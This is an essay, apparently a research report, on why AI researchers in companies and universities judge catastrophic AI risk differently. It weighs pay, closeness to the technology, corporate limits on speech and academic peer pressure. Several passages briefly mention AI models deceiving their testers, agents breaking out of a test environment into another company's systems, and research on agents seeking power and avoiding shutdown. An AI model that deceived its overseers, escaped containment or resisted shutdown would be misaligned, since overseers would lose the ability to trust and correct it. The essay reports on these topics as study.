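Employees of frontier companies, which train the most capable models, may have most of their wealth in a business that is worth hundreds of billions of dollars only if AI becomes extremely powerful. That gives them a reason to believe AI will become that powerful, which is also the starting point of most arguments for catastrophic risk. They can still deny the danger, as LeCun did at Meta while expecting machines to become smarter than people. But they can't comfortably give the most common reason for dismissing it, that such machines are a long way off.

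The leaders of these companies expect more from AI than most experts do. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises a panel of forecasters whose median member predicted significantly less progress than the heads of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Some of the skeptics Field and colleagues interviewed attributed such optimism to investors, who give frontier companies a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. This may be part of the explanation, but AI has advanced so quickly since those interviews that the leaders' expectations can't be dismissed as salesmanship. People who already believe in very powerful AI also tend to join these companies. Field's interviewees described "deep believers" leaving universities to do so.

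Some frontier company staff give estimates well above the 5% median. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher puts the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. High estimates from safety researchers are not surprising, because companies hire them to think about danger.

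Concern among the people who make the models more capable is harder to reconcile with the salary argument. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. When he resigned in September 2026, Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He also said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, company pressure affects what they say much more than what they believe. This is one person's account of his colleagues, but it is more credible because employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

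A ban on training the most powerful models might hardly affect the share price of a large, diversified technology firm. A researcher who improves phone camera software at such a firm therefore has less money at stake than someone at OpenAI, but also fewer reasons to think about catastrophic risk. If she dismisses it, inattention is a more likely cause than her pay. Some firms, however, are both diversified and developing the most advanced models. Field and colleagues count Google DeepMind and Meta as frontier companies, although Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, still earn most of their money from advertising. A researcher there can work on the most advanced models and own shares that don't depend entirely on them.

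Start-up founders often have nearly all their wealth in one small company. New safety rules that might cost a large company a fraction of its legal budget could bankrupt a firm with ten employees. A founder whose product runs on someone else's model also loses if governments restrict that model. Start-up founders perhaps have the strongest financial reason to dismiss the risk, but this depends on the business, since a founder who sells safety tests would profit from alarm.

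A single figure for "industry" combines all of these people. If frontier company staff are more worried than academics and start-up founders are less worried, the two differences could cancel out and leave a median of 5%. Company surveys would be much more informative if they recorded what respondents work on and how much of their wealth is in their employer's shares.

### Closeness to the technology

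People in different jobs also know different things, which could make judgements of risk differ between employers even if nobody cared about money. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied nuclear missile guidance, described an example in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The engineers who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy knew how many assumptions had gone into them. People who were committed to the missile programme but hadn't produced the figures trusted them most. Those further away, such as critics and supporters of rival weapons, were also doubtful. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty is lowest in the middle group.

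In AI, the people closest to the technology train and test the largest models. Those one step removed include founders who build products on these models and researchers in neighbouring areas of computer science. The certainty trough predicts that confident dismissal of risk will be most common in this second group. Someone who is unsure how advanced AI will behave need not be worried about it, but they can't also put the odds of extinction at one in 10 million.

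This explanation only partly competes with the incentive explanation, because MacKenzie's most confident group was also committed to the programme. A start-up founder who is certain that AI is safe may be too far from the research to see the problems, too invested to look for them, or both.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from their survey that there is more uncertainty among the researchers closest to AI. The evidence for this is thin, because none of their published comparisons ranks researchers by how closely they work with advanced models. Their comparison with the public sometimes shows the opposite. When asked about the use of text and images to train AI, 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. But some of the public had probably never thought about the question, which is a different kind of uncertainty from an engineer's.

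The AI Impacts survey contains some rough measures of expertise. Of respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56.3% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, close to the 58% of all respondents who did, so eminence makes little difference. Among those who had spent at least 20 years in their field, the share was 48%. People with long experience may have learned to distrust grand predictions about AI, or they may have more of a career to defend. Neither measure shows how close respondents are to frontier work, because an eminent professor may never have worked on a frontier model.

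Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction probability of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues point out that worried people may simply think about the subject more. (They also report that 71% of those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. That cannot be right if this group's median on the same question was 5%, as another of their tables has it.)

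Field's interviews fit the certainty trough badly, because the people closest to the technology were the most confident about where it was going. Most of the researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to AI that automates AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One former frontier company researcher attributed this confidence to having seen for himself how fast AI had progressed and how often arguments that progress would stall had proved false. Someone can be sure that AI will become very powerful but unsure whether anyone will be able to control it, which would explain why people with so much to gain from AI are so often afraid of it.

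Closeness to the technology and pay are hard to separate because they usually come together. Former employees have the knowledge without the salary, but many keep their shares, and Field interviewed only four of them, whose views on the path ahead were mixed. A frontier company could test this better by surveying its own staff anonymously. Its accountants and research engineers own the same kind of shares, but only the engineers work with the next model every day. If pay shaped their judgement, the two groups should give similar estimates of risk after adjusting for how many shares each person held. If closeness did, the engineers' estimates should differ, and the gap should widen whenever a new model surprised the people who had trained it.

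## How companies limit what their researchers say about risk

An anonymous survey can show what company researchers believe, but not what they are free to say under their own names. Companies can limit what their researchers say by reviewing papers before publication, restricting topics, imposing confidentiality terms, withholding shares and choosing whom to hire. To explain public dismissal, though, these measures would have to get researchers to deny the risk, which is much harder than keeping them silent.

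### IBM and the checkers program

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave a warning about automation that *Science* printed the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued that learning machines can outgrow some of their designers' limitations and so become both effective and dangerous. Wiener cited as evidence an IBM program that could beat its own programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of training. He also warned that if a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. A machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules for victory might win on points even if the nation did not survive. A newspaper clipping reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*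 carries the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil".

The programmer was Arthur Samuel, an IBM employee, who published a refutation in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* quotes its main argument. Samuel wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from rare malfunctions, its output contains only what someone put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". Samuel probably conceded more than he meant to with that last phrase, because Hinton's worry about subgoals is a worry about derived intentions.

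Samuel's argument suited IBM. *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck's account of the company in her book *Machines Who Think*. According to McCorduck, IBM's sales executives feared that customers would find the machines too threatening to buy, so they ran a campaign that presented the computer as a "quick moron". The idea that a machine can do only what we tell it to do, which is very close to Samuel's argument, became a kind of slogan. IBM's stockholders, meanwhile, complained about money wasted on playing games. According to the article, IBM then suspended its AI projects.

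Parts of this story are uncertain. McCorduck (2019), in *This Could Be Important*, recalls first hearing about the frightened customers from Samuel. In that version the worried man was Thomas Watson Sr., who died in 1956, whereas the Taiwanese article names his son. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) confirms that IBM's interest cooled and that an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI. But it gives no motive and says that work on checkers and chess continued. Ralph Gomory, IBM's head of research, told McCorduck in 1983 that the company had no bias against AI. She later accepted that IBM had taken AI very seriously "despite years of advertising to the contrary". There is good evidence that IBM cut back its support for AI and marketed computers as stupid, but it is less clear that the fear of scaring customers caused the cutback.

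There is also little sign that IBM made Samuel say something he didn't believe. *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), published while he was still at the company, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He later moved to Stanford, where he became a research professor in 1974, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*. If IBM had been filtering what he said, his statements should have changed after he left. But *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and described them as an almost paranoid obsession. He may have been defending his life's work, which would be motivated reasoning, but he already agreed with IBM, so the company had no need to filter what he said.

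### Review before publication

Google's review of its researchers' papers is much better documented. In 2020 the company began asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before working on certain "sensitive topics". These included face analysis, race, political affiliation, China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services, according to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Reuters did not name human extinction or loss of control over AI among the topics.

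In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. One paper was about recommender systems, which choose what to show people on services such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that they need not hide from the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version said instead that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed every reference to Google products.

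Other papers were changed less. A study of how AI systems can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text kept its main finding but lost a discussion of the legal risks. In another paper, a reference to mistakes by Google Translate was toned down.

Google declined to comment on the Reuters story. Earlier that month Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, had said the company supported research on AI ethics and was improving its review process, because too many checks can become cumbersome. Dean was responding to the dispute over Timnit Gebru, who had led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on the harms of language software, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Dean complained that the paper dwelt on possible harms and ignored efforts to reduce them. Reuters could not determine whether the paper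 had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

The recommender paper is the clearest case here of a company turning a warning into reassurance, and internal correspondence supports this account. It would be strong evidence that incentives explain how Google's researchers write about Google's products. It bears less directly on catastrophic risk, because a paper on extinction need not mention YouTube or expose Google to a lawsuit. A company that edits papers about polarisation could presumably edit papers about loss of control too, but these documents don't show Google doing so.

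By 2025, competition had become a major reason for holding papers back. Seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the *Financial Times* that stricter vetting had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" now had to wait six months. Researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind told the newspaper that the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

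Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that the company held back work that showed its own models performing worse or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A person close to DeepMind disputed part of this, telling the *Financial Times* that the company does publish research on security flaws once the affected firm has had a chance to fix them.

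An embargo like this hides impressive results as well as embarrassing ones. Academics who don't see a company's best methods may underestimate how fast AI is advancing, and the belief that powerful AI is far off has long been a common reason for dismissing the risk. Commercial secrecy could therefore unintentionally encourage dismissal outside the company. The effect is probably limited, because companies soon put much of what they learn into products that anyone can try.

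Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message quoted by *WIRED*, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm" (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). At least one colleague had also left. *WIRED*'s sources said OpenAI had become more guarded about negative findings, such as figures on the jobs AI might replace. Cunningham then joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*).

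Soon after Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a memo that the company should "build solutions" and not just publish research on "hard subjects", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. OpenAI responded publicly that it had hired a chief economist and widened its economic research to cover AI's benefits and its effects on society, as summarised in Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Kwon's memo doesn't forbid anything, but it might still discourage an economist from publishing unwelcome findings about unemployment. The evidence is weaker than in Google's case because it consists of one man's description and some anonymous sources, with no before-and-after text of a paper.

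A company can also break up a team whose papers are inconvenient. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, saying he wanted more freedom to publish. He announced that the company was disbanding the group he led on readiness for human-level AI and moving its staff to other teams (Fortune, 2024). In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of human-level AI were still at the company. He thought those who left had not coordinated and were "individually giving up". If he is right, the departures did as much as limits on speech to make the company sound less worried about risk.

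### Exit agreements and Kokotajlo's refusal

Most companies ask employees to keep trade secrets, and AI companies have good reasons to do so. It would be reckless to let staff publish the details of a model that could help someone make a weapon. A non-disparagement clause, by contrast, forbids criticism of the company even if it is based only on public information.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. OpenAI also told some departing employees that they couldn't take part in the sales it organised for staff shares unless they signed. Because OpenAI was a private company, those sales were the main way to turn shares into money.

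Kokotajlo refused to sign, which could have cost him $2 million in equity, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He said the shares made up most of his family's wealth. He later founded a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Kokotajlo had good reason to think he would lose his equity, so his case doesn't fit Michael I. Jordan's complaint that people who resign with a warning already have their stock options.

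Sam Altman replied publicly within about a day of the Vox report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He also wrote that the clause should not have been in any document, and that he hadn't known about it and was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. OpenAI apologised, removed the terms from its exit papers and told former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clause unless the promise was mutual.

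Altman may be right that OpenAI never took anyone's shares, but the threat could still keep former employees quiet. One with a mortgage and a million dollars in OpenAI shares would have been foolish to test it. Because the agreement was itself secret, outsiders who heard nothing from her might reasonably have concluded that she had nothing to report.

Still, the clause protected OpenAI's reputation, not that of AI in general. A former employee could probably have said that AI might kill everyone without disparaging the company, but saying that OpenAI was rushing a model past its safety tests would probably have counted as disparagement. The line is hard to draw in practice, and a cautious person would keep quiet about both, but the clause gave them no reason to tell reporters that the danger was imaginary.

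### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier companies published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter listed dangers ranging from entrenched inequality to loss of control of AI systems that could result in human extinction. It argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks did not involve breaking the law.

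The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by withholding shares;
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to allow open criticism, so long as trade secrets stay protected;
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

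OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline for staff. The hotline was the company's own, so it met at most part of the second request.

California has since put a narrower version of the idea into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, which covers much more than extinction. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting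 channel and keep anyone who uses it informed of what happens.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and discovers something alarming may not be covered. It applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to newspaper interviews. It therefore offers little help to a researcher who wants to say publicly that her employer is taking too much risk.

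In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, to give broader protection to employees and contractors who report AI dangers to regulators or Congress. In the European Union, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act from August 2026. This extension helps people who report violations, but the letter's complaint was that much of the danger is not covered by any rule.

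### What company researchers say anyway

These restrictions have not stopped employees from speaking publicly about catastrophic risk, which suggests that preventing such talk is not their main purpose. Neel Nanda signed the 2024 letter under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, and many employees of frontier companies have since signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The heads of some of these companies issue dire warnings themselves, as Alexander points out, so employees who agree with them are unlikely to get into much trouble for saying so.

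Companies seem to be more sensitive about specific findings than about general warnings. An employee can often say that AI might end the world, but may need permission to publish a failed test, an unflattering comparison or data on job losses. This would explain why Google edited papers about its products while frontier companies tolerate remarks about extinction, which sound far worse. As a result, a sceptical professor outside these companies hears general alarm from their staff but sees less of the evidence that might justify it, and could reasonably dismiss the alarm as hype.

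The hope of a future job could restrain people who aren't bound by a contract. A doctoral student who wants to join a frontier company, for example, might avoid criticising it by name. This pressure would be the hardest to document, because nobody needs to write anything down. General concern about catastrophe doesn't seem to prevent people from being hired, though. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, according to Alexander, and OpenAI later employed him to work on safety. The pressure may be stronger at firms whose leaders scoff at the risk, or at start-ups with no safety team.

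Public figures who leave a company can speak more freely, as Geoffrey Hinton did after Google and Jacob Coxon after Anthropic. Coxon said that senior colleagues sound calmer in the press than in private. This is direct testimony that they filter what they say publicly, but choosing milder words is not the same as denying the danger. The risk researcher Seth Baum has made a comparison with tobacco companies. Supporting it would require evidence that AI companies pay or press people to cast doubt on catastrophic risk, and the exit agreements and publication rules did not do that.

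Company limits on speech explain why some researchers stay quiet about AI risk better than they explain why others openly scorn it. An employer's rules might well make someone turn down an interview about extinction, but they don't explain why LeCun, as Meta's chief AI scientist, told a room full of reporters that the idea was ridiculous when he could have talked about something else.

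## Grants, publication and peer opinion in universities

A professor can call AI dangerous without consulting a press office or having shares withheld, but her career depends on other academics. They examine doctoral theses, review papers, fill jobs, award tenure (a permanent post) and advise the public agencies that fund research. If they think less of people who work on catastrophic AI risk, universities could end up full of researchers who ignore or dismiss it, even without pressure from companies.

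### Choosing a doctoral topic

A doctoral student has perhaps five years to produce work that a supervisor and a few examiners will recognise as good. In 2020, a student who wanted to study how AI might cause human extinction had little technical writing to build on. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the subject explicitly and at length, and set out to supply one. Their preface suggests four reasons for the gap:

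- Human survival involves so many people, present and future, that a single researcher can hardly take it on as a goal.
- Computer scientists had no culture of evaluating, in their publications, the harm a new technology might do.
- Most work that might help prevent extinction also helps with smaller problems, so authors tend to explain it by the smaller problem, which is more concrete.
- The idea first became popular as science fiction, and journalists kept illustrating it that way, which put some academics off.

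The missing culture and the association with science fiction are social pressures, so an incentive explanation can use both. The habit of explaining work in terms of smaller problems matters because it hides concern from anyone who counts papers. A student who worries about superhuman machines can write a thesis on warehouse robots that accept being switched off, and never mention extinction. This is a mild form of filtered speech, although she hasn't denied anything. Critch and Krueger say only that the four reasons "might have" caused the gap, and they give no figures on how many academics were put off.

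A student could also avoid the subject for ordinary reasons. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues summarised Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI, people will get exactly what they ask for and not what they want. This is a version of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what people actually intend. About 54% of respondents called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now. A hard problem is a risky choice for a student who needs several papers before her funding runs out. If her supervisor tells her that alignment is important, difficult and no more valuable to work on now than other problems, she will probably choose another topic, even though neither of them dismisses the problem.

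A newcomer may also wonder what people would think of her. About 55% of respondents to the same survey said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. They may have been thinking of filmgoers rather than their own students, but she still has some reason to fear that if she voices such a concern, her colleagues will think she misunderstands the research.

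Choosing to work on AI risk has become easier for students since 2020. Critch and Krueger wrote that year that existing AI systems were too limited to pose an existential risk, so a student had to work with theory or toy examples. Students can now run experiments on models that deceive their testers, and can read about agents that broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Most machine learning supervisors know how to supervise experimental work.

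### Getting the paper accepted

Machine learning researchers could long build distinguished careers without writing a word about harm. Abeba Birhane and colleagues took 100 of the most highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, half of them from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They went through more than 3,500 sentences, noting which values the authors appealed to and whether they discussed possible negative effects. Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), records that two people coded 40% of the papers and agreed fairly well. (Their score was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect.)

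In the published version of *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane and colleagues report that researchers mostly recommended their work for its performance, efficiency and novelty, and for how well it carried over to new cases. Of the papers studied, 15% connected the project to a social need, and 1% discussed its potential for harm.

So authors didn't need to discuss harm to succeed. The study can't show whether discussing it would have hurt them, because it has no comparison group of rejected or little-cited papers. A paper about a faster way to train a network may also have no particular harm to discuss, like most papers in pure mathematics. Incentives are more likely to affect which topics researchers think about. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes a feedback loop in which researchers prize performance, so others choose projects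 that will score well on it and neglect less measurable pursuits. A researcher can spend a whole career in that loop without encountering, let alone rejecting, an argument about extinction.

Some computer scientists found the silence about harm embarrassing. In a 2018 statement that Critch and Krueger quote at length, Brent Hecht and colleagues wrote that "rose-colored glasses are the normal lenses" through which their community viewed its work. They compared this to medical researchers writing about a treatment's benefits but not its side effects. They proposed that peer reviewers demand that papers and grant proposals consider negative effects as well as positive ones.

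In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every author to describe their work's potential broader impact on society and to disclose financial conflicts of interest. Until then, only a handful of machine learning papers had included a conflict-of-interest section, according to *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020). Authors who thought the impact requirement didn't apply to their work could say so. An analysis by Nanayakkara and colleagues, cited in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, found that the impact statements often avoided discussing negative consequences or described them in vague, abstract terms.

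In 2021, after one year, the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that includes a question about negative effects among many others on topics such as proofs, data and code. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), which collected the statements from all the 2020 papers, concludes that such a requirement needs the right incentives and clear guidance. The incentives were surely poor, since an author could write a vague paragraph without penalty, while a frank one gave reviewers something to object to.

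For *"That's Important, but..."* (2023), Kimberly Do and colleagues interviewed 20 people from various branches of computer science about whether they consider the unintended consequences of their work. Most thought this was important, but few did it. The main obstacles were that they had no set procedure for it and that academic life rewards fast progress and publication. The interviews weren't about catastrophic risk, but researchers who don't find time to consider how people might misuse their own software are unlikely to take on the longer task of considering whether their field could end in disaster.

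Reviewers do accept papers about catastrophic risk. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, in which Alexander Turner and colleagues prove that, in many environments and for most goals, an agent does best by keeping its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. In 2024 ICLR, another leading conference, accepted *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, in which Richard Ngo and colleagues argue that advanced AI could learn to seek power and undermine human control. In 2025 ICLR gave one of its outstanding paper awards to a study of why safety training changes chatbots so superficially. Field and colleagues report that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, had its own workshop at a major machine learning conference in 2026.

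Safety research is still a small part of the field. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that it made up about 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022, broadly defined. Much of it concerns the faults of current chatbots and doesn't require a position on extinction. Lists of accepted papers also omit work that reviewers rejected and material that authors cut because they expected trouble. A researcher can now publish on safety with a theorem or an experiment, but it is less clear whether she can do so with only an argument.

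### Jobs and the fear of looking like a crackpot

The most direct testimony about peer opinion comes from the 25 interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger conducted in August and September 2025. They asked about AI that automates AI research and the "intelligence explosion" that might follow, a narrower subject than catastrophic risk.

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 took part. They found seven through a literature search for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and eight through related workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR in 2024. The other ten came through recommendations and through contacts made at MATS, which trains people for AI safety research and funded the study. Seven participants worked at frontier companies and four had done so in the past. Nine were academics (three professors, one postdoctoral researcher and five doctoral students), three worked elsewhere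 in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and participants stayed anonymous.

Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. A larger group, most of them academics, accepted the possibility but weren't very worried about it.

Frontier companies and universities differed most in how much people talked about the subject. All seven frontier company researchers had thought about such scenarios and reported discussing them regularly at work. One said that company leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics had often given the matter little thought. "I don't even think the majority of AI researchers even think about this problem", one doctoral student said. A frontier company researcher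 found it ironic that academics seemed less aware of the subject than many politicians.

Two remarks describe an actual penalty. One participant said that in an academic setting "you can't talk about this, or we'll, lose funding or something". This is weak evidence that money explains academics' dismissal of AI risk, because the speaker worked at a frontier company, named no grant or funder, and trailed off into "or something". A doctoral student said that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion may find themselves "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people in Silicon Valley discuss it freely. The student was at least describing their own surroundings, where they would be likely to notice mockery.

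A professor described the same pressure in more respectable terms, saying that scepticism is "like a cultural thing in academia", where people who don't criticise an idea seem not to know enough about it. Yet the same professor could see no obstacle to AI doing the work of a doctoral student. Field and colleagues didn't ask whether the professor also says this to other academics. If they say it only to an interviewer who has promised anonymity, it would be an example of filtered speech.

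Academics' sceptical culture is partly justified by history. AI researchers promised human-like machines for decades and failed to deliver them, so a professor who scoffed at the latest forecast was nearly always right. Much of the evidence for this scepticism is now out of date. By the time of these interviews, as Field and colleagues mention, an OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But people who learned a rule from 40 years of experience don't usually drop it in three, so their continued scepticism can be explained without incentives.

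Local opinion seems to matter as well. Participants generally reported that their colleagues thought much as they did. A professor from China said that people there believe an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies mainly want to use AI to make money. Several participants reported similar doubts in Europe. (The picture of China is hard to square with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which people who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than others did.)

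Interviews with nine academics can't show how common mockery is, particularly since the sample wasn't random. The sample could understate the problem, because people who publish on self-improving AI have already decided to live with any ridicule, and the interviewers were less likely to meet those it had deterred. It could also overstate the problem, because contacts of a safety programme might be inclined to describe universities as closed-minded. Field alone sorted the remarks into themes, and an AI model, Claude, assigned participants to the categories in the paper's charts.

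None of the remarks that Field and colleagues report describes anyone losing a job or being refused tenure. Some researchers who worked on AI risk early in their careers also went on to faculty posts. As a doctoral student at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, Krueger helped write a research agenda about human extinction, and later held professorships at Cambridge and Montreal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), about whether a machine would let people turn it off, and then joined the faculty at MIT. These examples include only people who succeeded. Applicants who were rejected because of their interest in catastrophe would be hard to find, because hiring committees rarely give reasons and most applicants fail anyway.

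Tenure ought to weaken the pressure, since a professor who can't easily be fired risks less by looking like a crackpot. But Grace and colleagues found no sign that senior researchers were more worried than the rest, as they might be if fear for their careers had led researchers to talk themselves out of the risk. Among respondents who had started their doctorates by 2003, 54.7% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58.5% of those who had started by 2013 and 57.8% of all respondents. Because the survey was anonymous, we can't tell from it whether senior researchers speak more freely in public. Those who do speak freely disagree, as Bengio's warnings and Michael I. Jordan's scorn for them show.

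### Who pays for academic research

Professors also need money for students and computers, and much of it comes from technology companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the published CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. They counted direct support (grants and awards) and then any financial tie, which added past jobs, consulting, internships and company funding for doctoral or postdoctoral work.

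| Professors working on AI | Had a tie | No tie | Unknown | Share of known cases | Share if no unknown case had a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant or award | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| Any financial tie | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56% |

Even on the most cautious reading, more than half of these professors had taken money from one of the companies at some point. (In the paper's breakdown of AI professors with any tie, the rows for Stanford and Berkeley repeat those for AI ethics researchers, apparently by mistake. The totals are consistent.) A summer internship 20 years ago counts the same as a large recent grant. Abdalla and Abdalla also warn that the four universities they studied are elite and that the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

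The project's name alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit friendly scientists. Tobacco companies also set up a research council to fund independent work on smoking and health. According to a source that Abdalla and Abdalla quote, the people who controlled the money, usually lawyers, refused any proposal that acknowledged that smoking is dangerous. The council instead paid for basic cancer research and for research that might link lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds. Litigation revealed the motive in 1998.

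Abdalla and Abdalla have no such files on how technology companies choose which professors to fund, and they say plainly that they can't prove any intention to influence them. They think money bends research anyway, because applicants guess what a funder would like to read. (Google has used the same reasoning. It questioned research by a nonprofit critical of the company on the grounds that Oracle, a rival with a motive to hurt Google, was paying for it.)

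Company funding could plausibly influence researchers, though it would affect their choice of topics before their beliefs. An applicant for a Google award would be unlikely to propose to show that Google's research might end civilisation, but most applicants had no such study in mind anyway. Companies also seem to have been mainly buying AI research, with no special interest in quieting its critics. Among professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 of 33 (58%) had received company grants or awards. The share was the same among AI professors in general, and 44% among computer science professors outside AI.

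*The Elephant in the Room* (2023), by Mohamed Abdalla and others, found that industry's presence among authors in language technology research grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed and colleagues estimated that US government agencies outside defence spent $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, while industry spent more than $340 billion worldwide. Professors who want to study the largest models often need a company's permission or computers. This could make them careful about offending the company, though company and university researchers gave the same median probability of extinction in the 2023 survey.

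The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, judges proposals on intellectual merit and on "broader impacts", meaning benefits to society. The second criterion encourages applicants to promise such benefits. A researcher who thinks her field is dangerous can still apply, but she has to present the danger as something her project will reduce.

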